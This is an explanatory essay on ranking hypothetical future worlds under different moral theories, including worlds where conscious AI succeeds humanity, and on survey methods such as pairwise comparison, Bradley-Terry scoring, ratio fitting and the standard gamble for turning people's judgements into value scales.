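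Many people will see this apparent preference for extinction as a reason to reject the argument. Mogensen notes that the threshold for a tortured life could be so low that nobody may ever reach it, and that a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that extinction may not be permanent, since sentient life could re-emerge in a worse form. World E rules this out by definition, but no real policy could guarantee World E. Anyone who still finds the conclusion unacceptable can reject one of the premises. On the two-score version of the total view, the second premise is false because trivial harms, however many, can't outweigh deep goods.

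Animals could change the order too. They live in Worlds A, B, C and F but not in D or E. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens, and notes that a cod may produce a million young, almost all of which die early. People disagree about whether most animals have lives worth living. If wild animals added ten units of suffering to World A and no happiness, its score at *k* = 100 would fall from 500 to −500, putting World E first.

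Two ratios help separate the moral disagreement from the factual one. The normative ratio, or N-ratio, is how much more someone cares about reducing bad things than about increasing good ones. It corresponds to *k*, so at 100:1 she considers reducing bads a hundred times as important. The expected ratio, or E-ratio, is how much good she expects in the future for each unit of bad, so at 1,000:1 she expects a thousand times as much good. If her E-ratio is higher than her N-ratio, she expects the future to be good on balance and has reason to prevent extinction. If it is lower, preventing terrible suffering or improving the future matters more to her than preventing extinction.

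Suppose she thinks that, if conscious life survives, World A has a 60% chance, World C 30% and World F 10%. She then expects 785 units of happiness and 39 of suffering, an E-ratio of about 20:1. Given these odds, she should want conscious life to survive if her N-ratio is 5:1, but not if it is 50:1. World F contributes 30 of the 39 units of suffering. If she moved its 10% to World A, her E-ratio would rise to about 93:1, and she should want conscious life to survive with either N-ratio.

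The weakness of the N-ratio is that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. Someone might accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, yet accept a week of depression for one very good hour, and would then have several ratios. Researchers who run experiments on how members of the public make these trade-offs, covered later, have to specify exactly which kinds of happiness and suffering they mean.

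### Counting only people alive now

The person-affecting view defined here ignores everyone who doesn't exist yet. If *g*₁ to *g*ₘ are the further years of good life for each of the *m* people alive now, the value of a world is their average:

*V* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*

Years of misery count as negative. Nick Bostrom's person-affecting model also starts from the interests of existing people. It is discussed later, with the question of how much risk to accept.

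The view is attractive because failing to create someone has no victim. If World E comes about, the people who would have lived in the year 500,000 never exist, so they miss nothing. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The view also avoids some of the total view's heavy demands. According to *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the total view sometimes requires people to make great sacrifices to reduce the chance of near-term extinction only slightly.

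But the formula gives a strange result if World A turns into World F after everyone alive now has died. The people alive now still get their thousand good years, so this world ties with the original World A and beats World C, where life stays comfortable throughout. Many defenders would add that creating people with terrible lives is wrong, even though creating people with good lives is optional. This fixes the problem with World F, but if the formula counts future people's suffering but not their happiness, later generations can only make a world worse.

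A second problem is that different worlds contain different people. Thornley imagines a choice between creating Amy with a barely good life, at welfare level 1, and Bobby with a wonderful one, at 100. On "narrow" person-affecting views, either choice is permissible, since nobody is worse off for not existing. Thornley then adds the option of creating both at level 10. If creating Amy at level 1 is still permissible, we may choose an option that is worse for her than another in which everyone has a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If only creating Bobby is permissible, adding an option that would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. On "wide" views, we must create Bobby in the original choice, but Thornley argues that whether an act is permissible on these views can then depend on whether we pull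 one lever or two.

Defenders have replies. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's late idea that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Future people might then have claims on us, though these would be weaker than the claims of people alive now, or different from them. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, develops a version in which the reasons for an act depend wholly on the points of view of particular individuals. The more these replies count future people, the less the order of the worlds will resemble the one in the table.

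It is unclear whether a person-affecting view can explain why extinction seems so terrible. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines Jeff McMahan's explanation of why extinction seems the worst outcome of all and finds it incomplete. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) accepts that extinction would not be so bad on such a view, but notes other ways to affect the long-term future.

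A hybrid standard counts everyone but gives people alive now extra weight. If one more good year for the average living person is worth one unit of happiness, adding the total-welfare and people-alive-now columns gives World A 1,995 and World D 1,970, so A ranks slightly above D. The conversion rate is arbitrary, but the example shows that an evaluator can prefer A to D without treating future generations as worthless.

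### Putting a ceiling on value

The motive for a bounded view is to avoid the extreme gambles that the total view favors. MacAskill (2025) gives an example in a *Better Futures* essay written with Fin Moorhouse. One option is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future spread across the universe, with extinction otherwise. The other is a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, where a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is vastly better. A ceiling on value can avoid this result.

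The bounded column in the table puts a ceiling of 100 on happiness but none on suffering:

*V* = 100(1 − *e*^(−*H*/100)) − *S*

The first hundred units of happiness are worth 63 points and the second hundred only 23. World C's 600 units already score 99.8, so World D's 2,000 score barely more. World D also has more suffering, so it ranks below World C.

Size then becomes a problem. Twenty copies of World A have happiness and suffering scores of 100 each, so together they are no better than World E, and twenty-one copies are worse. Capping suffering with the same formula creates a different problem. One World F would score −56 but ten copies would score about −1, even though making World F ten times bigger surely doesn't make it better. The score rises because suffering has nearly reached its limit while happiness keeps adding points.

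Another option is to subtract suffering from happiness first and apply the ceiling to the result. The order is then the same as on the total view, but Worlds D, A and C all score between 99.7 and 100, which affects which gambles are worth taking. On the total view, an evaluator should choose a gamble between Worlds D and E over the certainty of World C if the chance of D is above 29%, but with the ceiling, the chance must be above 99.7%.

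MacAskill and Moorhouse object that tiny changes can then have enormous effects. If good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one pleasant solar system would make it one of the best possible futures. A defender can reply that this balance is very unlikely and that the total view's gambles are at least as hard to accept. The reply has some force, but it doesn't explain why a single solar system should matter so much in this case and so little in others.

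### Why most good futures may fall far short

All six worlds are small compared with what might be possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close in value to the best ones humanity could achieve. On their scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great". As a rough test, a view is fussy if, by its standard, a mostly-great future has less than a 1% chance when humanity survives but tries no harder than it does today to bring about the best outcome. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, though for different reasons.

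If value grows in proportion to resources, as it roughly does on the total view, a future can fall far short of the best one mainly because of scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A civilisation would also have to use its resources for the right things, because the best uses may be far better than almost all the others. The evidence cited for this is a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support, since the survey relies on people's memories and provides little evidence about minds very different from ours.

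A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily help. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humans affect so little of the total that value again grows almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to the difference humans make, and happiness and suffering count separately, the view becomes fussy about suffering. Suppose a pleasant civilisation around one star is enough for a mostly-great future, and bad things count as heavily as good ones. Devoting even one part in 10²² of a civilisation around 10²² stars to bad things could then prevent it from being mostly great. The main exception is a low ceiling that applies after subtracting bad from good. This view is "easygoing", but it has the solar-system problem, and if there is no floor on bad outcomes, it may rank extinction above survival with a small chance of a terrible future.

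On the total view, if World A occupies one star system, equally good worlds orbiting 10²² stars would be worth 10²² times as much. The gap between World A and World E looks tiny by comparison. Most arguments about extinction compare worlds like A and E, and on a fussy view both are worth close to zero compared with the best world.

A fussy view doesn't imply that humanity will fail to reach a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

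Someone unsure which standard is right could average them, but the result depends on how she puts them on a common scale. Suppose extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view. In one example, the solar-system utopia is then worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is about 0.53. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone comparing options of a fixed size should then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, which seems absurd.

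### What the lives of AI successors are worth

World D's rank changes more than any other world's because evaluators disagree about what its inhabitants are worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it, so for them World E is extinction and World D may not be. Much of the debate about whether AIs deserve moral consideration is about whether they could be conscious. The description of World D stipulates that its AIs are conscious, but that isn't enough to settle its rank.

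Suppose an evaluator multiplies the welfare of each AI system by *m*, where *m* = 1 gives it the same weight as a human's. On the total view, World D is then worth 1,970*m*. It beats World A if *m* is above about 0.51, World C if *m* is above about 0.29, and World B if *m* is above 0.003. The evaluator can therefore care far more about humans than about AI systems and still prefer World D to a future like today's. If the populations were equal, as in the original descriptions, World D would score 985 even at *m* = 1, just below World A's 995.

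The ranking also depends on what counts as welfare. If only conscious experience matters, machines in permanent bliss are doing very well. If a good life also requires knowledge, friendship or the appreciation of beauty, a world of such machines may have lost nearly everything of value. Someone who values diversity might object to a billion identical copies, however happy they are. Some people believe that human values are important in themselves. If they are right, the loss of humanity could remove almost all the value of the future even if its successors flourished.

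On a critical-level view, the evaluator also has to decide where one AI life ends and the next begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some digital beings might run for a single task and then shut down. If each run is a separate life, its welfare may be too low to reach the critical level, and a world full of happy but very brief lives could have negative value. The same world could be excellent if the runs belong to one long life.

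The people who die in 2050 each lose the thousand years they would have had in World A. Together, those years are only a thousandth of that world's total life over a million years, so the deaths barely affect the comparison on the total view, but they decide it on the person-affecting view. An evaluator who ranks World D low may therefore doubt that AI lives matter much, or she may refuse to let later happiness make up for killing everyone. Asking her to compare World D with World E would help show which is her reason, because everyone dies in both.

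### Worlds that may be incomparable

Sometimes neither of two worlds is better, but they aren't equally good either. Thornley's example is a choice between ten wonderful lives and a hundred very good ones. Suppose neither population seems better. If they were equally good, adding one more very good life to the hundred should make the larger population better than the ten. But the larger population may still not seem better, in which case the two weren't equally good to begin with.

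One way to allow for this is to use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. A world is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. Thornley compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. With a critical level of 0, the scores are 5 and 6, so the three-person population is better. With a critical level of 4, they are 1 and −6, so the one-person population is better. If the range includes both levels, the two populations are incomparable.

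The problem is that adding lives within the range can stop almost any loss from making a world worse. For example, a world might contain one person, at level 20. If her welfare falls to 19 and someone is added at level 2, the total rises from 20 to 21 at a critical level of 0 but falls from 16 to 13 at a critical level of 4, so the change is neither better nor worse. The same is true if her life becomes terrible, as long as enough people are added at level 2. By the same reasoning, adding enough mediocre lives to World F would make it no longer worse than World A.

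Thornley prefers to put the uncertainty in the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. One world is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every reasonable rate. A life with neither happiness nor suffering scores zero at every rate, so adding such lives leaves a world's score unchanged. In his illustration, a unit of suffering counts for between two-thirds and one and a half units of happiness. Throughout that range, the order of the six worlds is D, A, C, B, E, F.

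With a range from 1 to 100, only nine of the fifteen pairs have a definite order. World F is worse than every other world, World A is better than B, C and E, and World D is better than C. The other six pairs are incomparable: A–D, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–E and D–E.

The conflict over extreme suffering remains even if some populations can't be compared. Mogensen finds such incomparability plausible, but he shows that a weaker version of his argument works without assuming that all populations can be compared. Its conclusion is that some number of tortured lives, though perhaps not just one, outweighs any number of good ones.

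In practice, a researcher will have difficulty telling an incomparable pair from a tie, because an evaluator may answer "neither is better" in both cases. Thornley's example suggests a test. If the evaluator gives that answer for Worlds C and E, the researcher can make life in World C slightly better and ask again. If the evaluator considered the two worlds equal, she should now prefer World C. If she still can't choose, she probably regards them as incomparable, and giving both the same number would misreport her view.

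## Turning comparisons into a value scale

After describing the six worlds, a researcher must decide what to ask about them. Some questions yield only a ranking, however many people answer them, while others yield numbers whose differences show how much better people consider one world than another.

### Five kinds of question

The simplest method is to have the evaluator rate each world, say from 0 to 100, so six worlds take six questions. But *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) points out that ratings are hard to keep consistent, both between people and within one person, and that a finely divided scale may make this worse. An evaluator who gives World B a 70 before she has read about World A has only 30 points left for everything better. She also can't easily use the scale to show that she thinks one world is a thousand times better than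 another. Rating suits a quick first look, or a set of worlds too large to compare.

In a full ranking, she puts all the worlds in order at once. This is reasonable for six worlds, but it doesn't show how far apart they are. *Interval-valued Value Functions from Uncertain Preferences* (García-Zamora and Figueira, 2025) builds on the Deck of Cards method, which adds this information. The evaluator lays out one card per world, in order, and puts blank cards between neighbours to show the size of each gap. No blank card means a gap of one unit, one blank card means two units, and so on. Suppose she puts two blanks between E and B, none between B and D, one between D and C, and three between C and A. The gaps are then 3, 1, 2 and 4 units. With World E at 0 and World A at 100, each unit is worth 10 points, so B scores 30, D scores 40 and C scores 60. Nine blanks between F and E would put World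 F at −100. García-Zamora and Figueira also let people give a range, such as four to six units, when they can't give an exact number. The method works less well for enormous gaps, because they require too many blank cards.

In the third kind of question, the evaluator sees two worlds and chooses the better one. According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), schools mark essays this way because people judge better by comparing than by giving absolute marks. The method suits long descriptions like those of Worlds A to F, since the evaluator has to keep only two in mind. Its drawback is the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* worlds.

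The researcher can also use the same pairs to ask how many times better one world is than the other. For *n* worlds, *n* − 1 of these questions can be enough, for instance if every other world is compared with one reference world, but then the researcher can't check the answers against each other. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) describes a compromise that takes 2*n* − 3 comparisons, in which the evaluator first picks the best and worst items and then compares all the others with both.

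The last kind shows a small set of worlds, usually four, and asks for the best and the worst. With four worlds, the two answers give the order of every pair except the middle two. A world's score is the number of times she picked it as best minus the number of times she picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) cites evidence that 1.5*n* to 2*n* such sets are enough for reliable results. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the format more reliable than rating scales for the same number of annotations, though their task was judging how positive or negative language is.

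| Question | Number for *n* worlds | For six worlds | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | *n* | 6 | rough numbers |
| Full ranking | 1 | 1 | an order |
| Choice between two, every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 15 | an order |
| Choice between two, merge sort | at most about *n* log₂ *n* − *n* + 1 | at most 11 | an order |
| "How many times better?" | *n* − 1 to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 5 to 15 | ratios |
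| Best and worst of four | 1.5*n* to 2*n* | 9 to 12 | an order and rough scores |

With six worlds, asking people to pick the best and worst from sets of four takes more reading than asking them to compare every pair. They would read 36 to 48 descriptions in nine to twelve sets, compared with 30 in all fifteen pairs. Sets would take less reading for the 26 outcomes on Globaia's chart, with at most 208 descriptions compared with 650 for every pair.

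### Sorting with fewer questions

Merge sort is a standard computing method that orders a list without comparing every pair of items. It splits the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best remaining item in each.

An evaluator would rank six worlds A, C, D, B, E, F, from best to worst, but she doesn't know this order yet. The program splits the worlds into A, B, C and D, E, F. In the first half, it shows her B and C, then A and C, which is enough to give the order A, C, B. Two more questions give D, E, F. To merge the halves, it shows her A and D (she picks A), C and D (C), B and D (D), and B and E (B). Nothing is left in the first half, so E and F go at the end. She has answered eight questions instead of the fifteen needed to compare every pair, and she could have faced at most eleven. The reduction is greater for larger sets. Ten worlds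 need at most 25 questions instead of 45.

A merge sort saves questions by assuming that her preferences are transitive. If she prefers A to C and C to B, the program never asks her to compare A and B, so it would miss a preference for B over A. The sort will always produce a ranking, even if her preferences are circular. To detect such cycles, a researcher has to ask about some of the skipped pairs as well.

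Other programs use earlier answers to choose each new pair, picking the one expected to be most informative. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people. It helped when their moral preferences were fairly stable, their answers contained little noise and the program's model of them was roughly right. When preferences changed drastically partway through and involved many features, choosing pairs at random did as well or better. People judging future worlds for the first time may well change their minds as they go, and with only fifteen pairs it is safer to ask about all of them.

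### What an 80% majority measures

Large surveys often ask each person only a few either-or questions and combine the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each world a score *s* and sets the chance that world *i* beats world *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

If 80% of evaluators choose World A over World B, the odds are 4 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. Only gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also predicts choices between worlds that nobody has compared. If 80% also choose B over E, the gap between A and E is twice ln 4, the odds are 16 to 1, and about 94% should choose A over E.

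The 1.39 gap measures how much people agree that World A is better, not how much better it is. If evaluators compared World A with a copy in which everyone has one extra mild headache a year, and 99% chose the original, the gap would be ln 99, or about 4.6, more than three times the gap between A and B. They would agree because the choice is easy, but hardly any of them would say that the headaches matter more than the difference between lasting prosperity and life as it is today.

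Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to the way companies train chatbots on people's choices between answers. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so training gives the two improvements equal weight. They prove that no training method that uses only which answer people prefer can always find the best chatbot.

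Noise affects the gaps too. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the judgements with random choices, and the ranking hardly suffered. But if 30% of evaluators chose at random in the example above, the majority for A would fall from 80% to 71%. The order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink by about a third, from 1.39 to 0.90, even though nobody's values had changed.

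However, if people slip more often when two options are close in value, the share of slips contains some information about how close they are. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a Bradley-Terry model can learn a significant amount about strength of preference from plain choices. But this can only work where people's choices are divided. If everyone prefers World A to both World E and World F, the choices alone can't show which gap is larger.

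Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, each of which took only about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. On answers held back for testing, a model trained on the payments predicted payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This comparison favoured the first model, because it had learned from the same kind of data as the test. Payment also makes little sense for comparing worlds, because nobody can buy a future for everyone and what people offer depends on how rich they are.

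### Fitting ratios that disagree

The question "How many times better?" is directly about size, but it requires a zero point. If World E is the zero point, "A is 10 times as good as C" means that the gap between A and E is 10 times the gap between C and E. World E itself is then left out of the comparisons.

Suppose an evaluator says that A is 10 times as good as C, that C is 5 times as good as B, and that A is 20 times as good as B. Her first two answers imply that A is 50 times as good as B, so she has contradicted herself by a factor of 2.5. The usual remedy is to find the values that come closest to all three answers at once. Because ratios multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms, which add. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the logarithms of the three values, the task is to make this sum as small as possible:

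(*a* − *c* − ln 10)² + (*c* − *b* − ln 5)² + (*a* − *b* − ln 20)²

The contradiction amounts to ln 2.5, or about 0.92, and the best fit shares it equally, about 0.31 for each answer. In ordinary numbers, it divides each of the first two ratios by 1.36 and multiplies the third by 1.36:

- A is about 7.4 times as good as C.
- C is about 3.7 times as good as B.
- A is about 27 times as good as B.

These ratios are consistent, since 7.4 × 3.7 is about 27. With World E at 0 and World A at 100, World C scores about 14 and World B about 4.

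A calculation that is easier to picture gives the same numbers. Any two of her three answers are enough to link all three worlds, so each pair of answers gives its own ratio between A and B, and these ratios can be averaged. Her first two answers imply that A is 50 times as good as B, and each of the other two pairs implies that it is 20 times as good. The geometric mean of 50, 20 and 20 (the cube root of their product) is about 27. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) extends this equivalence to sets with missing comparisons.

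Some comparisons can be missing if the rest connect every world to every other, at least indirectly. Csató and Bozóki explain that otherwise there is no unique answer. For example, an evaluator might compare only A with C, and D with an improved version of D, without showing how human worlds compare with AI ones. One more comparison, between a human world and an AI world, would link the two groups. For groups of unlike things, a discussion of *relative value functions* recommends making the easy comparisons within each group and one difficult comparison between the groups, with a wide range for the difficult one.

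Statisticians treat the fit as a regression. The logarithm of each answer is the true gap plus a random error:

ln(answer) = *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ + error

The disagreement among the answers then gives an estimate of their error, and that estimate shows how far to trust the fitted values. The example has three answers and two unknown gaps, which leaves one spare answer for estimating the error. The typical error is a factor of about 1.7. With so little data, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of A to B runs from about 0.1 to 6,600, so the "27" is nearly useless on its own. If the evaluator had compared five worlds in all ten pairs, with errors of the same size, the interval would run from about 12 to 62.

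This treatment assumes the errors are independent and similar in size. Comparing A with C is probably easier than comparing A with D, in which case the harder answers should count for less. More questions won't correct an error that affects every answer. For example, someone who says "a thousand times" whenever she means "a lot" can give perfectly consistent answers that still contain this error.

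### A trial with six researchers

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built a small web application, the utility function extractor, that combines ratio questions with a merge sort. The user compares two items at a time and says how much more valuable the first is than the second. As *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* explains, the program gives one reference item the value 1 and expresses the value of every other item relative to it. Possible uses include comparing moral goods, policies and the moral weight of different kinds of beings.

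Sempere tried this method with six researchers whose judgement he respected, including Fin Moorhouse, co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*. Each spent one to two hours valuing the same 15 research documents, ranging from a wiki stub to an influential book. Sempere expected their answers to agree well enough to serve as a common standard for judging new projects.

The participants ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much the documents differed in value. The best document was worth about 10⁵ times as much as the worst for Moorhouse, and more than 10¹² times as much for Gavin Leech. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 40 million.

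Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued one document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. This implies that the first was worth 400 times the fourth, but when he compared them directly, he put the ratio at 33. Elsewhere, one set of comparisons implied that two documents differed in value by a factor of 10, while another set implied a factor of 50,000. Leech's comparisons were generally consistent because he took care to make them so.

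Sempere concluded that the estimates were too noisy to use as the standard he had wanted. They were noisy partly because the participants worked quickly and some were unsure whether "value" meant, for example, all the good a document did or only the good that would not have happened without it. But a wide range is not necessarily a mistake. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the wiki stub and the book by multiplying three factors: the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with a question at least 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. An evaluator who multiplies population, duration and quality of life could deliberately reach equally large ratios between worlds.

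Research documents are easier to judge than future worlds because they already exist, and the six participants were specialists in the field. If even specialists agree on the order of the documents but not on how far apart they are in value, evaluators of future worlds are unlikely to agree more. A study that reports only the order will therefore overstate their agreement.

Averaging different people's ratios with the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. Suppose one evaluator says that World C is 10 times as good as World B and another says that B is 10 times as good as C. With B as the unit, C is worth 10 to the first evaluator and 0.1 to the second, an average of 5.05. With C as the unit, B also averages 5.05, so each world appears to be about five times as good as the other. The geometric mean is consistent because it is 1 with either unit, but neither evaluator believes the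 two worlds are equally good.

### Why ratios fail below zero

Sempere's program assumes that every item has positive value. This assumption fails if an evaluator thinks that any of the worlds is worse than World E.

Suppose World A is worth 100 and World F is worth −50. World A is then "−2 times as good" as World F, which is hard to make sense of. If World F drops to −1,000, the ratio moves closer to zero, from −2 to −0.1, even though the gap between the worlds has widened. The fitting method also fails, because negative numbers have no real logarithms. Ratios are erratic for worlds with values just above zero, too. An evaluator who moves World B from 0.1 to 0.01 has barely changed her mind about it, but World A goes from 1,000 times as good as World B to 10,000 times as good.

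One fix is to ask about distances, which are always positive: "How many times larger is the gap between E and F than the gap between A and E?" An answer of 3 puts World F at −300 when A is at 100. This works in principle, but people have to compare two differences among three worlds, which many will find hard to follow. Asking about a gamble is more natural.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the evaluator chooses between a middling world for certain and a gamble between a better world and a worse one, the same kind of choice that set the museum's score in the Saturday example. The researcher varies the risk of the worse world until the evaluator finds the two options equally good. If she accepts a 50% risk, the next offer might carry 75%, and if she refuses that, the next might carry 62.5%. Five answers narrow the risk at which the options are equally good to a range of about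 three percentage points.

Suppose she is indifferent between World B for certain and a gamble on World A with a risk *p* of World E. The two options must then have the same expected value:

*u*(B) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(A) + *p* × *u*(E)

Solving for the risk gives

*p* = (*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / (*u*(A) − *u*(E))

The numerator is what she could gain by moving from World B to the best outcome, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. With *u*(A) = 1, *u*(B) = 0.3 and *u*(E) = 0, the highest risk she would accept is (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.7. In a survey, the researcher works backwards from the risk the evaluator accepts. If she accepts a risk of up to 70% but no more, World B has a value of 0.3.

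The scale can also include World F, which is worse than World E. The researcher asks the evaluator to choose between World E for certain and a gamble that gives World F with probability *q* and World A otherwise. World A is worth 1 and World E is worth 0, so if she is indifferent at *q* = 10%, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *u*(F) = 0, and World F is worth −9. If she is indifferent at 1%, it is worth −99.

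Many people dislike risk itself, and this distorts the scale. Suppose the evaluator, comparing the worlds calmly, thinks World B has 0.3 of the value of World A, but she would keep World B rather than accept any gamble with more than a 40% risk of World E. The formula then puts World B at 0.6. Her caution has doubled World B's apparent value, and it would also raise the apparent value of any other world offered as a certainty.

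Whether this is a distortion depends on how the number is used. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale fits a person's choices among gambles, so it includes the caution behind those choices. Their theorem does not guarantee that the scale also measures how good the worlds are. If policymakers use the 0.6 and then add their own safety margin, they count the same caution twice.

Some of the effect comes from certainty, which makes the safe option unusually attractive. The researcher can remove this part of the effect by making both options risky. She might offer a choice between a 50% chance of World B and a smaller chance of World A, with World E as the outcome otherwise in both cases. An evaluator who values World B at 0.3 should be indifferent when the chance of World A is 15%. If the evaluator's answer to this version implies a much lower value for World B than the first answer did, certainty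 was inflating the first value.

Someone may also refuse every gamble on moral grounds, because she thinks nobody has the right to risk everyone's life. Taken literally, her refusal implies that World B is exactly as good as World A. But she is judging the act of imposing the risk rather than comparing the worlds, so the question should say that the outcome will be decided by chance and not by anyone's choice. How much risk people should accept in practice is a separate question, covered later with the economic models.

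### Checking one evaluator against herself

Before comparing evaluators with one another, a researcher should check how consistent each one is, most directly by repeating a question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and counted how often a participant chose the same patient when the patients and their features appeared in a different order. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six such choices, some easy and some hard, twice within each session and again across sessions. Comparing consistency within and across sessions helps to separate carelessness, which should show up within minutes, from a real change of mind.

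Someone who answered at random would match her earlier choices half the time. If she guesses a fraction *g* of the time and otherwise answers firmly, her repeated answers will match at a rate of (1 + (1 − *g*)²)/2. A match rate of 82% therefore means that she is guessing a fifth of the time.

For ratio questions, the researcher can look for contradictions among sets of three answers, like the factor of 2.5 in the example above. Csató and Bozóki describe a standard measure that compares the inconsistency of a person's answers with the average for answers filled in at random. By convention, inconsistency below a tenth of that average is acceptable. The three answers about A, B and C just pass. But the random answers use only the numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals, so there is little reason to trust the threshold for worlds, where someone may sincerely answer "a million times".

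The measure is more useful during the survey, as a prompt to recheck an answer. In an experiment that Csató and Bozóki discuss, a participant answered fifteen questions comparing six summer houses. A version of the measure that allows for unanswered questions jumped after the seventh answer, although the completed set would have passed. A program can point out such an answer while the evaluator still remembers why she gave it. She may have misread a description, so letting her revise the answer is better than letting the least-squares fit hide the contradiction.

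A harder test checks whether an evaluator's ratios agree with her choices about gambles. The evaluator who judged World A 27 times as good as World B has put B at about 0.037 on a scale from 0 (World E) to 1 (World A). By the standard gamble formula, she should give up World B for a 4% chance of World A and a 96% chance of World E, but few people would. If she refuses, either she exaggerated the ratio or she dislikes the gamble for some reason other than the value of the worlds. The researcher should ask her which before using either number.

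### When one person holds several values

All these methods assume that each world has one true value for the evaluator and that her answers scatter around it. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who holds several values and may have no settled way of trading them off. They study automated decision rules, such as those for allocating kidneys, but part of their model also applies to comparing worlds.

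In the model, each value has a weight and may favour one option or the other. The weighted support for each option goes into a separate total. If the sum of the two totals is very small, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. Flanigan and Si's example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the totals are large but nearly equal, she is in conflict. Their example of this is a trolley that will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers.

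Suppose an evaluator gives a weight of 0.4 to human survival, 0.35 to self-government and 0.25 to wellbeing, and thinks Worlds C and D are equal in wellbeing. World C gets 0.4 points for survival, and World D gets 0.35 for self-government, because its AI systems rule themselves while the humans of World C do not. The total is 0.75 and the difference is 0.05. If she can decide only when the difference is at least a quarter of the total, here about 0.19, she is in conflict. If she instead compares World C with a copy whose flags are a different colour, she is indifferent, because the two worlds don't differ in anything she values. If she has to choose, her answers may split almost evenly in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model will then estimate almost no gap between the worlds in either. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of theirs in which conflict and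 indifference cannot occur.

Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney decisions each. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so in at least two decisions.

When people are forced to choose while undecided, the resulting error depends on how they resolve their indecision. Flanigan and Si simulated people who tossed a coin, people who followed their most important value, and people who favoured the candidate more like themselves. The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but the worst decisions lost between 17% and 39%. Favouring the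 more similar candidate did the most damage. A human evaluator torn between Worlds C and D could easily favour her own kind in the same way, which would make World D look worse than her values imply.

Allowing the simulated people to answer "undecided" made the estimated weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was about 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, on a measure that runs from 0 to 2. An "undecided" answer helps because it shows that the two sides are close or that little is at stake. However, the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real people may answer "undecided" to avoid thinking.

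Whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning. A survey about worlds should still record the two answers separately, because a conflict, like the incomparable pairs discussed earlier, is not a tie.

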